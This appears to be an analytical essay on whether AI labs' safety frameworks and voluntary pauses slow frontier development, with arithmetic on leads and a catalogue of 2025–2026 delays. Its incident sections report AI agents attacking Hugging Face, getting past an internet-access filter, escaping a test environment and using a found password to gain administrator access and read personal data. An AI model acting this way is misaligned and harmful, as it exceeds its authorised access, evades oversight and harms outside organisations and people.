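Few companies had made strong commitments to halt development. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks on this commitment. Four companies scored 50 percent, the highest score, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. They also found it unclear who has the final say, or a veto, over decisions such as pausing. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who in other industries help to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

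The frameworks scored little better overall, from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing practice on each of the 65 criteria would have scored only 54 percent. The criteria adapt a risk management framework that Campos and others proposed in early 2025, so the scores measure companies against his standard and aren't independent evidence that the standard is right. They are also based on what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.

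Weaker policy text lowers the chance that a company will have to stop. How much this affects its speed depends on how likely the stop was, how long it would have lasted and whether the company would have gone through with it. The table multiplies these factors for some invented cases, assuming that the company would never have stopped without the promise.

| Chance that a model triggers the halt | Length of the halt | Chance that the company keeps its word | Average halt |
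|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6 months | 50 percent | 9 days |
| 10 percent | 6 months, but interim measures avoid half of all halts | 50 percent | 4 to 5 days |
| 50 percent | 2 years | 50 percent | 6 months |
| 50 percent | 2 years | 5 percent | 18 days |

The first two rows resemble the October 2024 change. In those rows, interim measures halve the expected halt, which saves the company less than a week. The last two rows are closer to the old requirement for protection against state-backed hackers. Dropping a promise like that could matter far more than all the smaller revisions together, but only if the company would have kept it. Karnofsky's doubts about voluntary slowdowns suggest it probably wouldn't have.

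Neither study can show how fast a company would have developed AI without a framework, because Zhu compared each version with the one before it, and Stelling and colleagues compared each framework with an ideal. The critics have good evidence that these policies leave companies free to continue in most circumstances, and that companies have mostly used revisions to give themselves more discretion. This evidence undermines the claim that the policies reliably force a pause, but it doesn't establish that they have sped up development.

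## The view that one company's slowdown does not slow the field

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, published in February 2026, removed the company's promise to stop unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, dangerous AI arrives at about the same time, and the careful company has less say over what happens next. This argument would count against almost any voluntary pause. Simple arithmetic shows when the claim about timing is right.

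### Anthropic's reasons

In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which no party can achieve alone what all could achieve together. Its old policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, but the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer contribute to safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

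Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Kaplan argued that if others were going ahead anyway, Anthropic would most likely become irrelevant if it stopped, and would not add to the total risk if it continued. He denied that the company had made a U-turn. He said that if all its competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was committed to doing at least as well.

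Karnofsky gave more weight to the pressure inside the company not to find that a model had crossed a threshold that would trigger a halt. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

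Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its new threshold for automated research. We would expect this if the old penalty had discouraged such findings. But Anthropic's models had also improved, and the company had clarified the threshold in April, so the timing is only weak evidence for Karnofsky's claim.

It is better evidence about timing. The new threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. According to GovAI, Anthropic had previously used the same measure for the higher of its two old thresholds. People also expected the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that threshold, so the promise that Anthropic dropped in February might well have taken effect by the end of the year. Critics had asked why the company couldn't wait until the last possible moment to drop it, and Karnofsky had answered that that moment "could be relatively soon".

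### What was dropped and what replaced it

The table compares the old and new policies, using the text of version 3.0 and GovAI's account of the changes.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable | Anthropic delays development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
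| Future safeguards | Named safety levels for two steps beyond current abilities | A "strong argument" that the risk is low, recommended to the whole industry |
| Theft of model weights by states | Protection required at the higher thresholds | Protection recommended to the industry; Anthropic keeps its existing security and funds ambitious research into better security |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, with a published case for safety required at the lower one | One threshold, roughly the old higher one, with no such case required of Anthropic alone |
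| Careless rivals | Start from strict safeguards and perhaps lower them if a rival lacks them | Start from weaker safeguards and raise them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

The last row describes a change in the default. Anthropic could respond to its competitors under both versions, but it used to need a reason to relax its safeguards and now needs one to tighten them. It did not lower any safeguard it already had.

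Anthropic replaced its promise to stop with two kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets out public goals, which it calls "ambitious, yet achievable" and not hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous too, it must compare their abilities and safeguards with its own and describe what it has done to seek regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both approve the report.

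Anthropic's Roadmap has led to safety work without the threat of a halt. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed a goal due in January 2027. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, meant to match everything that participants in its public bug bounty could find. Missing the goal would have embarrassed the company but not delayed a model.

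Karnofsky also expected Risk Reports to be more honest, because admitting a danger would no longer trigger an enormous penalty. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says it is very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning goals their developers did not intend. But if they do, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A company that had to prove its models safe to keep training would have had a strong reason to leave out that judgment about its safeguards. But Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed threshold that could halt development, danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

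Version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. If all rivals with models past or near the automated research threshold can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are as good. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can make that argument itself or no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The policy gives no number for "soon" or "significant".

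Anthropic did not restore the general promise to stop in any later version, and it kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, in July. That appendix listed only three situations in version 3.0, but by July the company had also promised to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The promise about leads would take effect only if Anthropic met the research threshold and also had clear evidence that its rivals were not close behind. Karnofsky admits that such evidence is hard to get, especially about models that rivals are still training or using only internally. He describes these clauses as a way to signal intentions and thinks both their benefits and their downsides are small.

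### "Binding ourselves to the mast"

Critics objected first to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound to resist the Sirens. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When someone complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called the complaint lazy.

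Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. Mowshowitz accepts this as a plain reading of the original comment, but thinks senior staff still gave a false impression that benefited the company. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee, thinks critics took Hubinger's words out of context, but concedes that many employees showed poor judgment by making the commitments sound much firmer than they were.

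Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression. He replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. GovAI points out that this warning was in a footnote. The warning made every commitment conditional in principle, but a reader could easily have missed it.

Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of an old promise. He argued that stopping because of the promise would make it look as though Anthropic had accidentally committed itself to dropping out of the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back. The dispute over broken promises is therefore largely separate from whether a lone pause would have worked.

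### An argument open to every company

Kaplan's reasoning applies equally to OpenAI and Google. Each could say that stopping alone would help nobody, and each could be right. *Who Can Say No?* describes how every company, acting alone and in good faith, then moves faster than any of them thinks wise. Garrison Lovely made a similar complaint about Anthropic, writing that a company that has decided the race is better with it than without it can never decide not to race.

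One company's departure can also reduce the total risk without slowing the frontier. In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies each carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month. If one stops and the others carry on unchanged, the total falls from about 3 percent a month to about 2. Kaplan's claim that Anthropic adds no risk therefore holds only if its departure would increase the risk from the remaining companies by about as much as it removed. That could happen if they hired its staff or took over its customers, or if Anthropic's safety research had been making their models safer.

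Karnofsky rejects the idea that companies are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer everyone to hold back but does better by racing, whatever the others do. He believes some rivals would welcome the chance to overtake Anthropic. If he is right, Anthropic cannot reach an agreement with those rivals by showing that it is willing to slow down. But he says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause, voluntary or otherwise, looked like a real alternative.

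Other companies might also use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises to pause. GovAI notes that many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could now do this without adding anything like its Risk Reports. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, since he doesn't believe any of these companies would have paused for long anyway. He argues that a company that made such a promise only to look good would have abandoned it as soon as it became expensive to keep.

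### Whether a leader can set norms

Amodei believes that one company can change how others behave, which he calls a "race to the top". In the second of his pacing essays, he describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

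If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they might also copy a slowdown, which would weaken the argument for dropping the promise to pause. Mowshowitz adds that a company can fall a little behind without losing much influence, because it can set an example from second place. But a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, one of Anthropic's critics, includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), along with Amodei's answer, in which he named choices that had required the company to give something up, including its delay of a model called Mythos.

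Karnofsky also argues for staying in front because the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. If a company falls behind and then asks the government to slow everyone down, people will suspect that it only wants time to catch up. Rivals who think they are winning will also resist regulation harder. He doesn't rule out a lone pause, and has a private document on the circumstances that might justify one, but he doesn't want to commit to it in advance because so much depends on the politics and the evidence at the time.

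A commenter on his post objected that political will can be changed. The commenter wrote that Amodei opens many of his essays by dismissing a pause, when he could tell the public that one is possible and desirable. GovAI made a milder version of this point, arguing that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it had by early 2026. Amodei's later proposals for a law partly answer this criticism, though he still rejects a general pause.

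### From company delay to frontier delay

The frontier date for a capability is the earliest date on which any company reaches it. Suppose the leader would have reached it on date *T* and the runner-up *L* weeks later. If the leader is *d* weeks late and the runner-up doesn't change its plans, the new frontier date is the earlier of *T* + *d* and *T* + *L*. So

frontier delay = min(*d*, *L*)

If the delayed company would not have been first, the frontier delay is zero. Here is the arithmetic for a six-week delay.

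| Runner-up's distance behind | Frontier delay if the leader is delayed | Who gets there first | Frontier delay if a company behind the leader is delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 0 weeks | The rival | 0 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | The rival | 0 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks | The delayed leader | 0 weeks |

The six weeks here are the company's delay in reaching a particular capability. That delay may be shorter than the halt that caused it, because the company's computing power keeps growing during the halt.

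Anthropic's argument is right in the top row and wrong in the bottom row, and it gets stronger as the halt gets longer. If the company has a 12-week lead, a six-week halt delays the frontier by the full six weeks, but a two-year halt delays it by only 12 weeks, about a ninth of the company's own delay. Karnofsky was worried about a halt of potentially years, and for a halt that long he is largely right that the field would carry on. The same reasoning doesn't show that a delay of a few weeks is pointless.

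A company can also use up its lead. If it starts 12 weeks ahead and has three six-week delays without making up time in between, the first two each set the frontier back six weeks and the third has no effect on it.

Often no company leads for long. Suppose two equally good companies each release a model every six months, taking turns, so that the best available model improves every three months. If one company starts releasing every model six weeks late, the capabilities it would have reached first arrive six weeks late and the other company's arrive on time, so the frontier is delayed by three weeks on average.

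Under the same formula, each company can be right that its own restraint does not slow the field, even though restraint by all of them could. If two companies are level, a six-week delay at only one of them does not delay the frontier, but a six-week delay at both delays it by six weeks.

### How large the leads are

On 30 November, Amodei estimated that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, 2026). He gave these figures to show that Anthropic's latest delay, of at least six weeks, was a substantial sacrifice.

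If "a few months" means about 12 weeks, a six-week delay at the leading company would set the frontier back by the full six weeks. So Amodei's own figures are evidence against the idea that a short slowdown by one company cannot slow the field, if that company is in the lead.

Whether Anthropic is in front depends on the capability. In April, Mowshowitz thought it was arguably in the lead overall. But a company can be ahead in programming and behind in mathematics, and may withhold its best model for months. "Often" also covers many cases in which the gap is smaller. Suppose Anthropic estimated that it had an even chance of reaching some capability first and that, if it did, its lead was equally likely to be 0, 4 or 12 weeks. Its six-week delay would then set the frontier back by about 12 days on average.

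China's gap with the leading American companies limits how far the United States, rather than a single company, could slow the frontier on its own. If the best Chinese company was nine months behind and every leading American company then fell a year behind schedule, the frontier would be nine months late, because the Chinese company would get there first. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. But according to Mowshowitz, he also thinks the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions.

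Neither estimate separates out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Open models can't determine when a capability first appears while closed models are ahead of them. But they do affect how long a dangerous capability is limited to a few companies, because that period ends when open models catch up. One company's pause at the frontier doesn't extend it if the developers of open models keep improving on their own.

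### Copying, racing and imitation

So far we have assumed that the rival ignores the delay. In practice, it might depend on the leader's work, speed up to overtake the leader, or slow down as well. The table shows how each response changes the effect of a six-week delay at the leading company. The sizes of the responses are invented.

| Rival's response | Rival level with the leader | Rival 4 weeks behind | Rival 12 weeks behind |
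|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| It relies on copying, and is late by half as much as the leader | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| It speeds up and arrives 2 weeks early | 2 weeks earlier than without the delay | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| It has a 1 in 4 chance of matching the delay | 1.5 weeks on average | 4.5 weeks on average | 6 weeks |

The rival's response matters most when the race is close. When the lead is 12 weeks, a six-week delay has the same effect whichever of these responses the rival chooses.

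Rivals can copy a leading company by hiring its staff, learning which methods worked, stealing its secrets, or distilling its models (training a new model on their answers). Companies clearly fear this. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. According to Mowshowitz, the companies that promised embedded evaluators the same access as employees have withheld some of it, partly to protect intellectual property. These precautions don't show how much time copying saves rivals.

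The effect on rivals also depends on what the leader delays. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new models, whereas Mathur describes a postponed training run. If Anthropic withholds a finished model, its rivals immediately lose the chance to distil it. If it postpones training, they lose that chance only when the model would have come out, and they can keep copying the models already on sale until then. If better security makes Anthropic's models harder to copy, its lead may last longer, but its rivals will slow down less when it pauses.

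The fear that rivals will speed up rests mostly on reasoning. Karnofsky expects that a lone pause would galvanise other developers and probably help them raise money and recruit. That seems plausible for a year-long halt but less so for a six-week one, because companies in a close race are presumably already going about as fast as they can, and new money takes time to turn into working data centres. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but this doesn't show that any rival sped up, because a company that slows down loses ground even if its rivals keep the same pace.

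A rival's release during the delay also would not show that the rival had taken advantage of it. If Google released a much stronger model in December 2026, its engineers would almost certainly have begun training it before Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. Better evidence would be a rival bringing forward a training run or moving computing power into research after the announcement, but outsiders rarely see either.

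Imitation has the best record, though mainly for measures that cause little delay. GovAI counts 11 companies that published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. When Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Publishing a framework or admitting evaluators doesn't require a company to delay a model, so these cases are weak evidence of whether rivals would match a six-week postponement. Matching it would mean giving up revenue and perhaps falling behind competitors.

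Recruitment might eventually spread a more burdensome practice, such as delaying training until safeguards are ready. If researchers preferred to work for companies that did this, other companies would have a reason to do the same. But Amodei's candidates had to choose a company and explain their choice to the ones they turned down, which takes months. A single short delay would probably be over before this pressure had much effect.

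### When a lone delay would slow the field

One company's slowdown most clearly slows the field when that company has a long lead, because each week it waits can delay the frontier by a week, and it can still arrive first. Karnofsky never thought it totally implausible that responsible scaling policies could lead a few developers far ahead of everyone else to slow AI development somewhat. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead covers the same situation. If Anthropic had a six-month lead with a model that crossed the research threshold, and kept the promise until the lead was gone, it could delay the frontier by up to six months.

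If Anthropic's lead is only a few months, what it has promised depends on whether its leaders consider that lead significant. If they consider 12 weeks significant, they would have to delay for up to 12 weeks while they built their case for safety. If they don't, they could continue immediately, even though a 12-week delay would have set the frontier back by 12 weeks. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the minimum lead it considers significant.

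Even without a long lead, the leading company can slow the field by delaying its own work if rivals depend heavily on its models and methods, because they would be delayed too, whether or not they wanted to slow down. This dependence also makes it less convincing to argue that a company loses influence by slowing down, since rivals who rely on its work can't easily get ahead of it.

A company's delay can also slow the field if it persuades rivals to slow down too. For a six-week delay to push back the frontier by six weeks, every company less than six weeks behind the leader must slow down enough not to get there sooner. If two rivals are that close and only one agrees, the frontier still advances when the other gets there. Karnofsky's doubts matter most here, because a single close rival that sees the delay as an opportunity can cancel the effect of the others' restraint. A law that bound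 every close competitor would not depend on that company's goodwill.

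## The delays on record and what caused them

AI companies held models back before any of them had a safety framework. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version until November for fear of misuse. Amodei led the research team that built the model, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of Anthropic. No written framework required that delay, so when a company that has one stops something, we can't assume that the framework is the reason.

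### Safeguards without a halt

The clearest case of a written threshold taking effect was in May 2025, and it did not stop development or release. Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was safely below its threshold for biological weapons, so its policy required the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had them ready, and it announced them and released the model on 22 May.

If the framework slowed Anthropic here, it did so before the launch. Engineers fitting classifiers into production systems weren't doing other work, and the launch may have waited for them. Outsiders wouldn't see either effect unless Anthropic had announced a launch date and missed it.

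Anthropic may also have been closer to pausing training than it appeared. Under the policy then in force, it had to pause pretraining of any new model as capable as Opus 4 until ASL-3 security was in place. About a week before the launch, it narrowed that security standard, the change that Greenblatt criticised. The change avoided a pause in training its next models if Anthropic's security met only the narrower standard, and had no effect on speed if its security met the original standard too.

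### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's longest known delay was to the release of Claude Mythos, which Amodei says was held back from February to June 2026. In April the company announced a preview version but let only selected organisations use it, because it considered the preview too dangerous for the public. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement.

In an October post on X that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has an interest in showing that his company makes sacrifices, but the claim is plausible because rivals had four months to release their own models.

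A lead among models on sale is different from a lead in development, though. METR tested an early version of Mythos in March, about three months before the delay ended. If Anthropic's researchers were using the model in the meantime, the delay may have cost the company revenue without slowing its next model much. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives some support for this possibility. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

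Management's judgment explains Anthropic's four-month wait to release Mythos better than any clause requiring it to stop. The February 2026 policy was in force for nearly all of that time. Its two promises to delay apply only to a company with a model at or near the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic did not say it had met that threshold until November. Anthropic might still have worried that releasing Mythos would break its broader promises about safeguards, but those promises let the company decide how long to hold a model.

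Anthropic has since held back the general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve, but it has continued to release others. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November.

### OpenAI at its Critical threshold

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model would reach Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help.

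The promise came into play in summer 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and reports by Reuters, Axios and Agence France-Presse give this sequence:

- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its agents probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face of 11–13 July.
- 7 August: It announces that it cannot rule out that its forthcoming model Astra is at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't meet its strengthened controls.
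- 18 August: It announces that it has paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold.
- 28 August: It ends the hold on the large run.
- 1 September: It names GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level.
- 3 September: It begins releasing Astra to selected customers.

The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The first release came only 27 days after the first warning about the Critical level.

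Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the promise took effect. If it applied from 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out the Critical level, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had specified adequate safeguards. It halted only the work that fell short of its strengthened controls, which would be enough if those controls were the safeguards the framework called for. If the promise applied only from 1 September, it may never have required a halt, because by then OpenAI evidently considered its safeguards good enough for the release it began two days later.

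The second reading leaves a large gap in the promise. A company that decides when to declare a threshold crossed can build its safeguards first and declare it afterwards. This might be perfectly safe if the company restricts the model in the meantime, as OpenAI partly did. But it means that a model can reach the level a stop clause covers without the clause ever stopping anything.

The partial pause of 7 August is still the best candidate for a halt caused by a written clause. OpenAI referred to a level in its framework that has a stop clause, and it stopped work on the model. However, the company had learned only 18 days earlier of its agents' probable role in the Hugging Face attack, and its managers might well have tightened control over their strongest model even without a framework.

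OpenAI's two-week training pause looks more like a response to the attack. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that OpenAI paused some training over safety concerns after its models hacked Hugging Face. In Gan's scenario, a two-week halt to all capability research delays the end of the period by about five days. OpenAI stopped only one kind of training, so the pause by itself probably delayed its later models by less than that. The hold on its largest run could have caused a longer delay, depending on when OpenAI had planned to start it.

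### Anthropic's pauses after its own incidents

Four Anthropic models also got out of their testing environments and into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, according to NDTV's summary of Anthropic's share prospectus. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An error had left the testing environment connected to the internet, although the instructions said web access should be disabled.

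In one of these sessions, an early version of a model kept pursuing an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to get administrator access to another organisation's system. It then obtained more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic notified everyone affected and said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

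The company then suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks during training. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described the training pause as lasting several weeks. The pause did not cover lower-risk environments, and Opus 5.5 came out about three weeks after the post.

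The incidents are enough to explain this pause. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while these failures also required a badly configured test. The pause may have delayed some skills that Anthropic would have trained in the riskier environments, but it's hard to say by how much without knowing what share of its training used them.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's broadest halt began after another incident, on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered more than training.

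News organisations disagree about which incident mattered most. Lotz, like the Press Trust of India, attributes the pause to a model that gained unauthorised internet access. The Associated Press links it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Both accounts attribute the pause to something agents had done, and neither cites a capability threshold.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That condition sets no date and leaves OpenAI to judge whether it has been met. Lotz, writing on 30 November, places the delay in September and doesn't say when training resumed. The length of the pause therefore isn't established, and its wide scope alone isn't enough to conclude that it delayed OpenAI more than the August pauses did.

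On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for public release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is a problem with the model's behaviour, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical levels measure capabilities. Managers seem to have acted on a worrying test result even though no threshold required them to. The decision cancelled a release, but OpenAI could still have used what it learned from the model to build the next one.

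### Anthropic postpones its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic had recently decided that training the next generation would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that the delay was proactive and was not caused by an incident or a credible concern about one.

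Anthropic had told investors about the delay five weeks earlier in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company disclosed there that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the weights. Amodei's essay later added alignment as a reason. The company may have widened its plans between the filing and the essay, or it may have told investors only the reason that seemed most relevant to them.

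Anthropic decided by 26 October to postpone a training run planned for November. The run hadn't begun, though some headlines called this a halt to training. Postponing a run wastes less time and money than interrupting one, since training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. A move from "November to January" could mean a delay of as much as 13 weeks, from 1 November to 31 January, which is more than twice the minimum that Amodei gave.

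A good deal of work continued:

- Customers kept access to Anthropic's current models, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out.
- Smaller-scale research went on. In a footnote, Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News.
- Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work over the previous few months, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and more than 100 others were moving. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also reports that Anthropic was reviewing its training environments and pretraining data to improve alignment.

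The reassigned researchers could stay in safety work beyond the six weeks. If they do, and Anthropic doesn't replace them, capability research loses their ideas for as long as they are away. A postponed training run, by contrast, can make up some of the lost time by using better methods and newer chips.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay. In Gan's scenario, a six-week halt to all capability research delays the end of the period by 15 days. The models differ in other ways, but it makes sense that Lifland's figure is smaller, since only the large run is postponed and research continues.

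### Why Anthropic postponed it

The passage announcing the delay doesn't mention Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, and the policy's clauses don't match the circumstances well, though the company could have been applying it without saying so. When Anthropic decided on the delay, it had not yet announced that it had met the research threshold. One of its promises to delay also requires clear evidence of a lead, which Anthropic is unlikely to have had, since Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

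The clause promising to "strongly consider" a pause in other cases fits best, and it leaves the decision to management. Amodei, the chief executive, had already called for slower progress in his first pacing essay in September, so the delay looks like him applying his own view.

Anthropic's managers were unusually free to delay, and outside shareholders who objected would have had little power to reverse the decision. Under the governance arrangements in the prospectus, a company that the founders control holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects.

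A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the "delay" was part of an ordinary development cycle, in which Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be egregious and that an employee would probably expose it. Moving more than 100 people to other work is also a large disruption to accept just for show, so safety was probably a real motive, although the original schedule may have had some slack.

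The six-week delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. But an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

### Fourteen days for each new model

Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period in the same essay. It begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During this period, researchers may not use that model for work meant to make future models more capable. They may use it for security and safety research once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Researchers can still use older models for capability research, and the rule does not require Anthropic to stop training.

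This written rule applies even without a dangerous test result or incident. Anthropic adopted it as an experiment, separately from the stop clauses in its policy, and decides for itself which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. The second decision could matter a great deal, because a researcher who uses the new model to find flaws in a training method is doing safety work and may also be improving the next model.

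Lifland expects the rule to slow development more than postponing the run, if Anthropic follows it for the whole period in which AI takes over AI research. In his group's modelling, the wait delays full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delay is longer for later milestones because more models have had to wait by then, which is consistent with Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days for superintelligence. But these figures assume that Anthropic keeps following a rule it has only just begun to test.

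### Meta and Google

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. He apparently thinks companies can make such decisions case by case, which is nearly the opposite of promising in advance to stop. ETV Bharat did not link the delay to any threshold in Meta's framework, so it belongs with the discretionary cases.

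Google's record is harder to interpret. It shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News, while continuing to release smaller models in the Flash line. It also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. Companies also drop models that perform poorly and start with small releases for commercial reasons. Neither case counts as a safety delay without evidence that safety was the reason, so the table below omits both.

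### Sorting the cases by cause

The table gives the main trigger for each case. Several had more than one.

| Case | What stopped | How long | Main trigger | Written stop clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Nothing | No halt | Written threshold | Not triggered; safeguards were ready |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos, February 2026 | General release | About four months | Management's discretion | None that clearly applied |
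| OpenAI, work on Astra, 7 August 2026 | Internal work that didn't meet stronger controls | Length not established | Written threshold | Probably |
| OpenAI, latest models, August 2026 | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Incident | None known |
| OpenAI, largest planned run, August 2026 | One reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Incident | Possibly |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk training environments and some cyber tests | Several weeks | Incident | None known |
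| OpenAI, most capable models, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and inference with tools | End not established | Incident | None known |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned October release | Shelved | Management's discretion, after a test | None known |
| Meta, a Muse model, by September 2026 | Release | Length not established | Management's discretion | None known |
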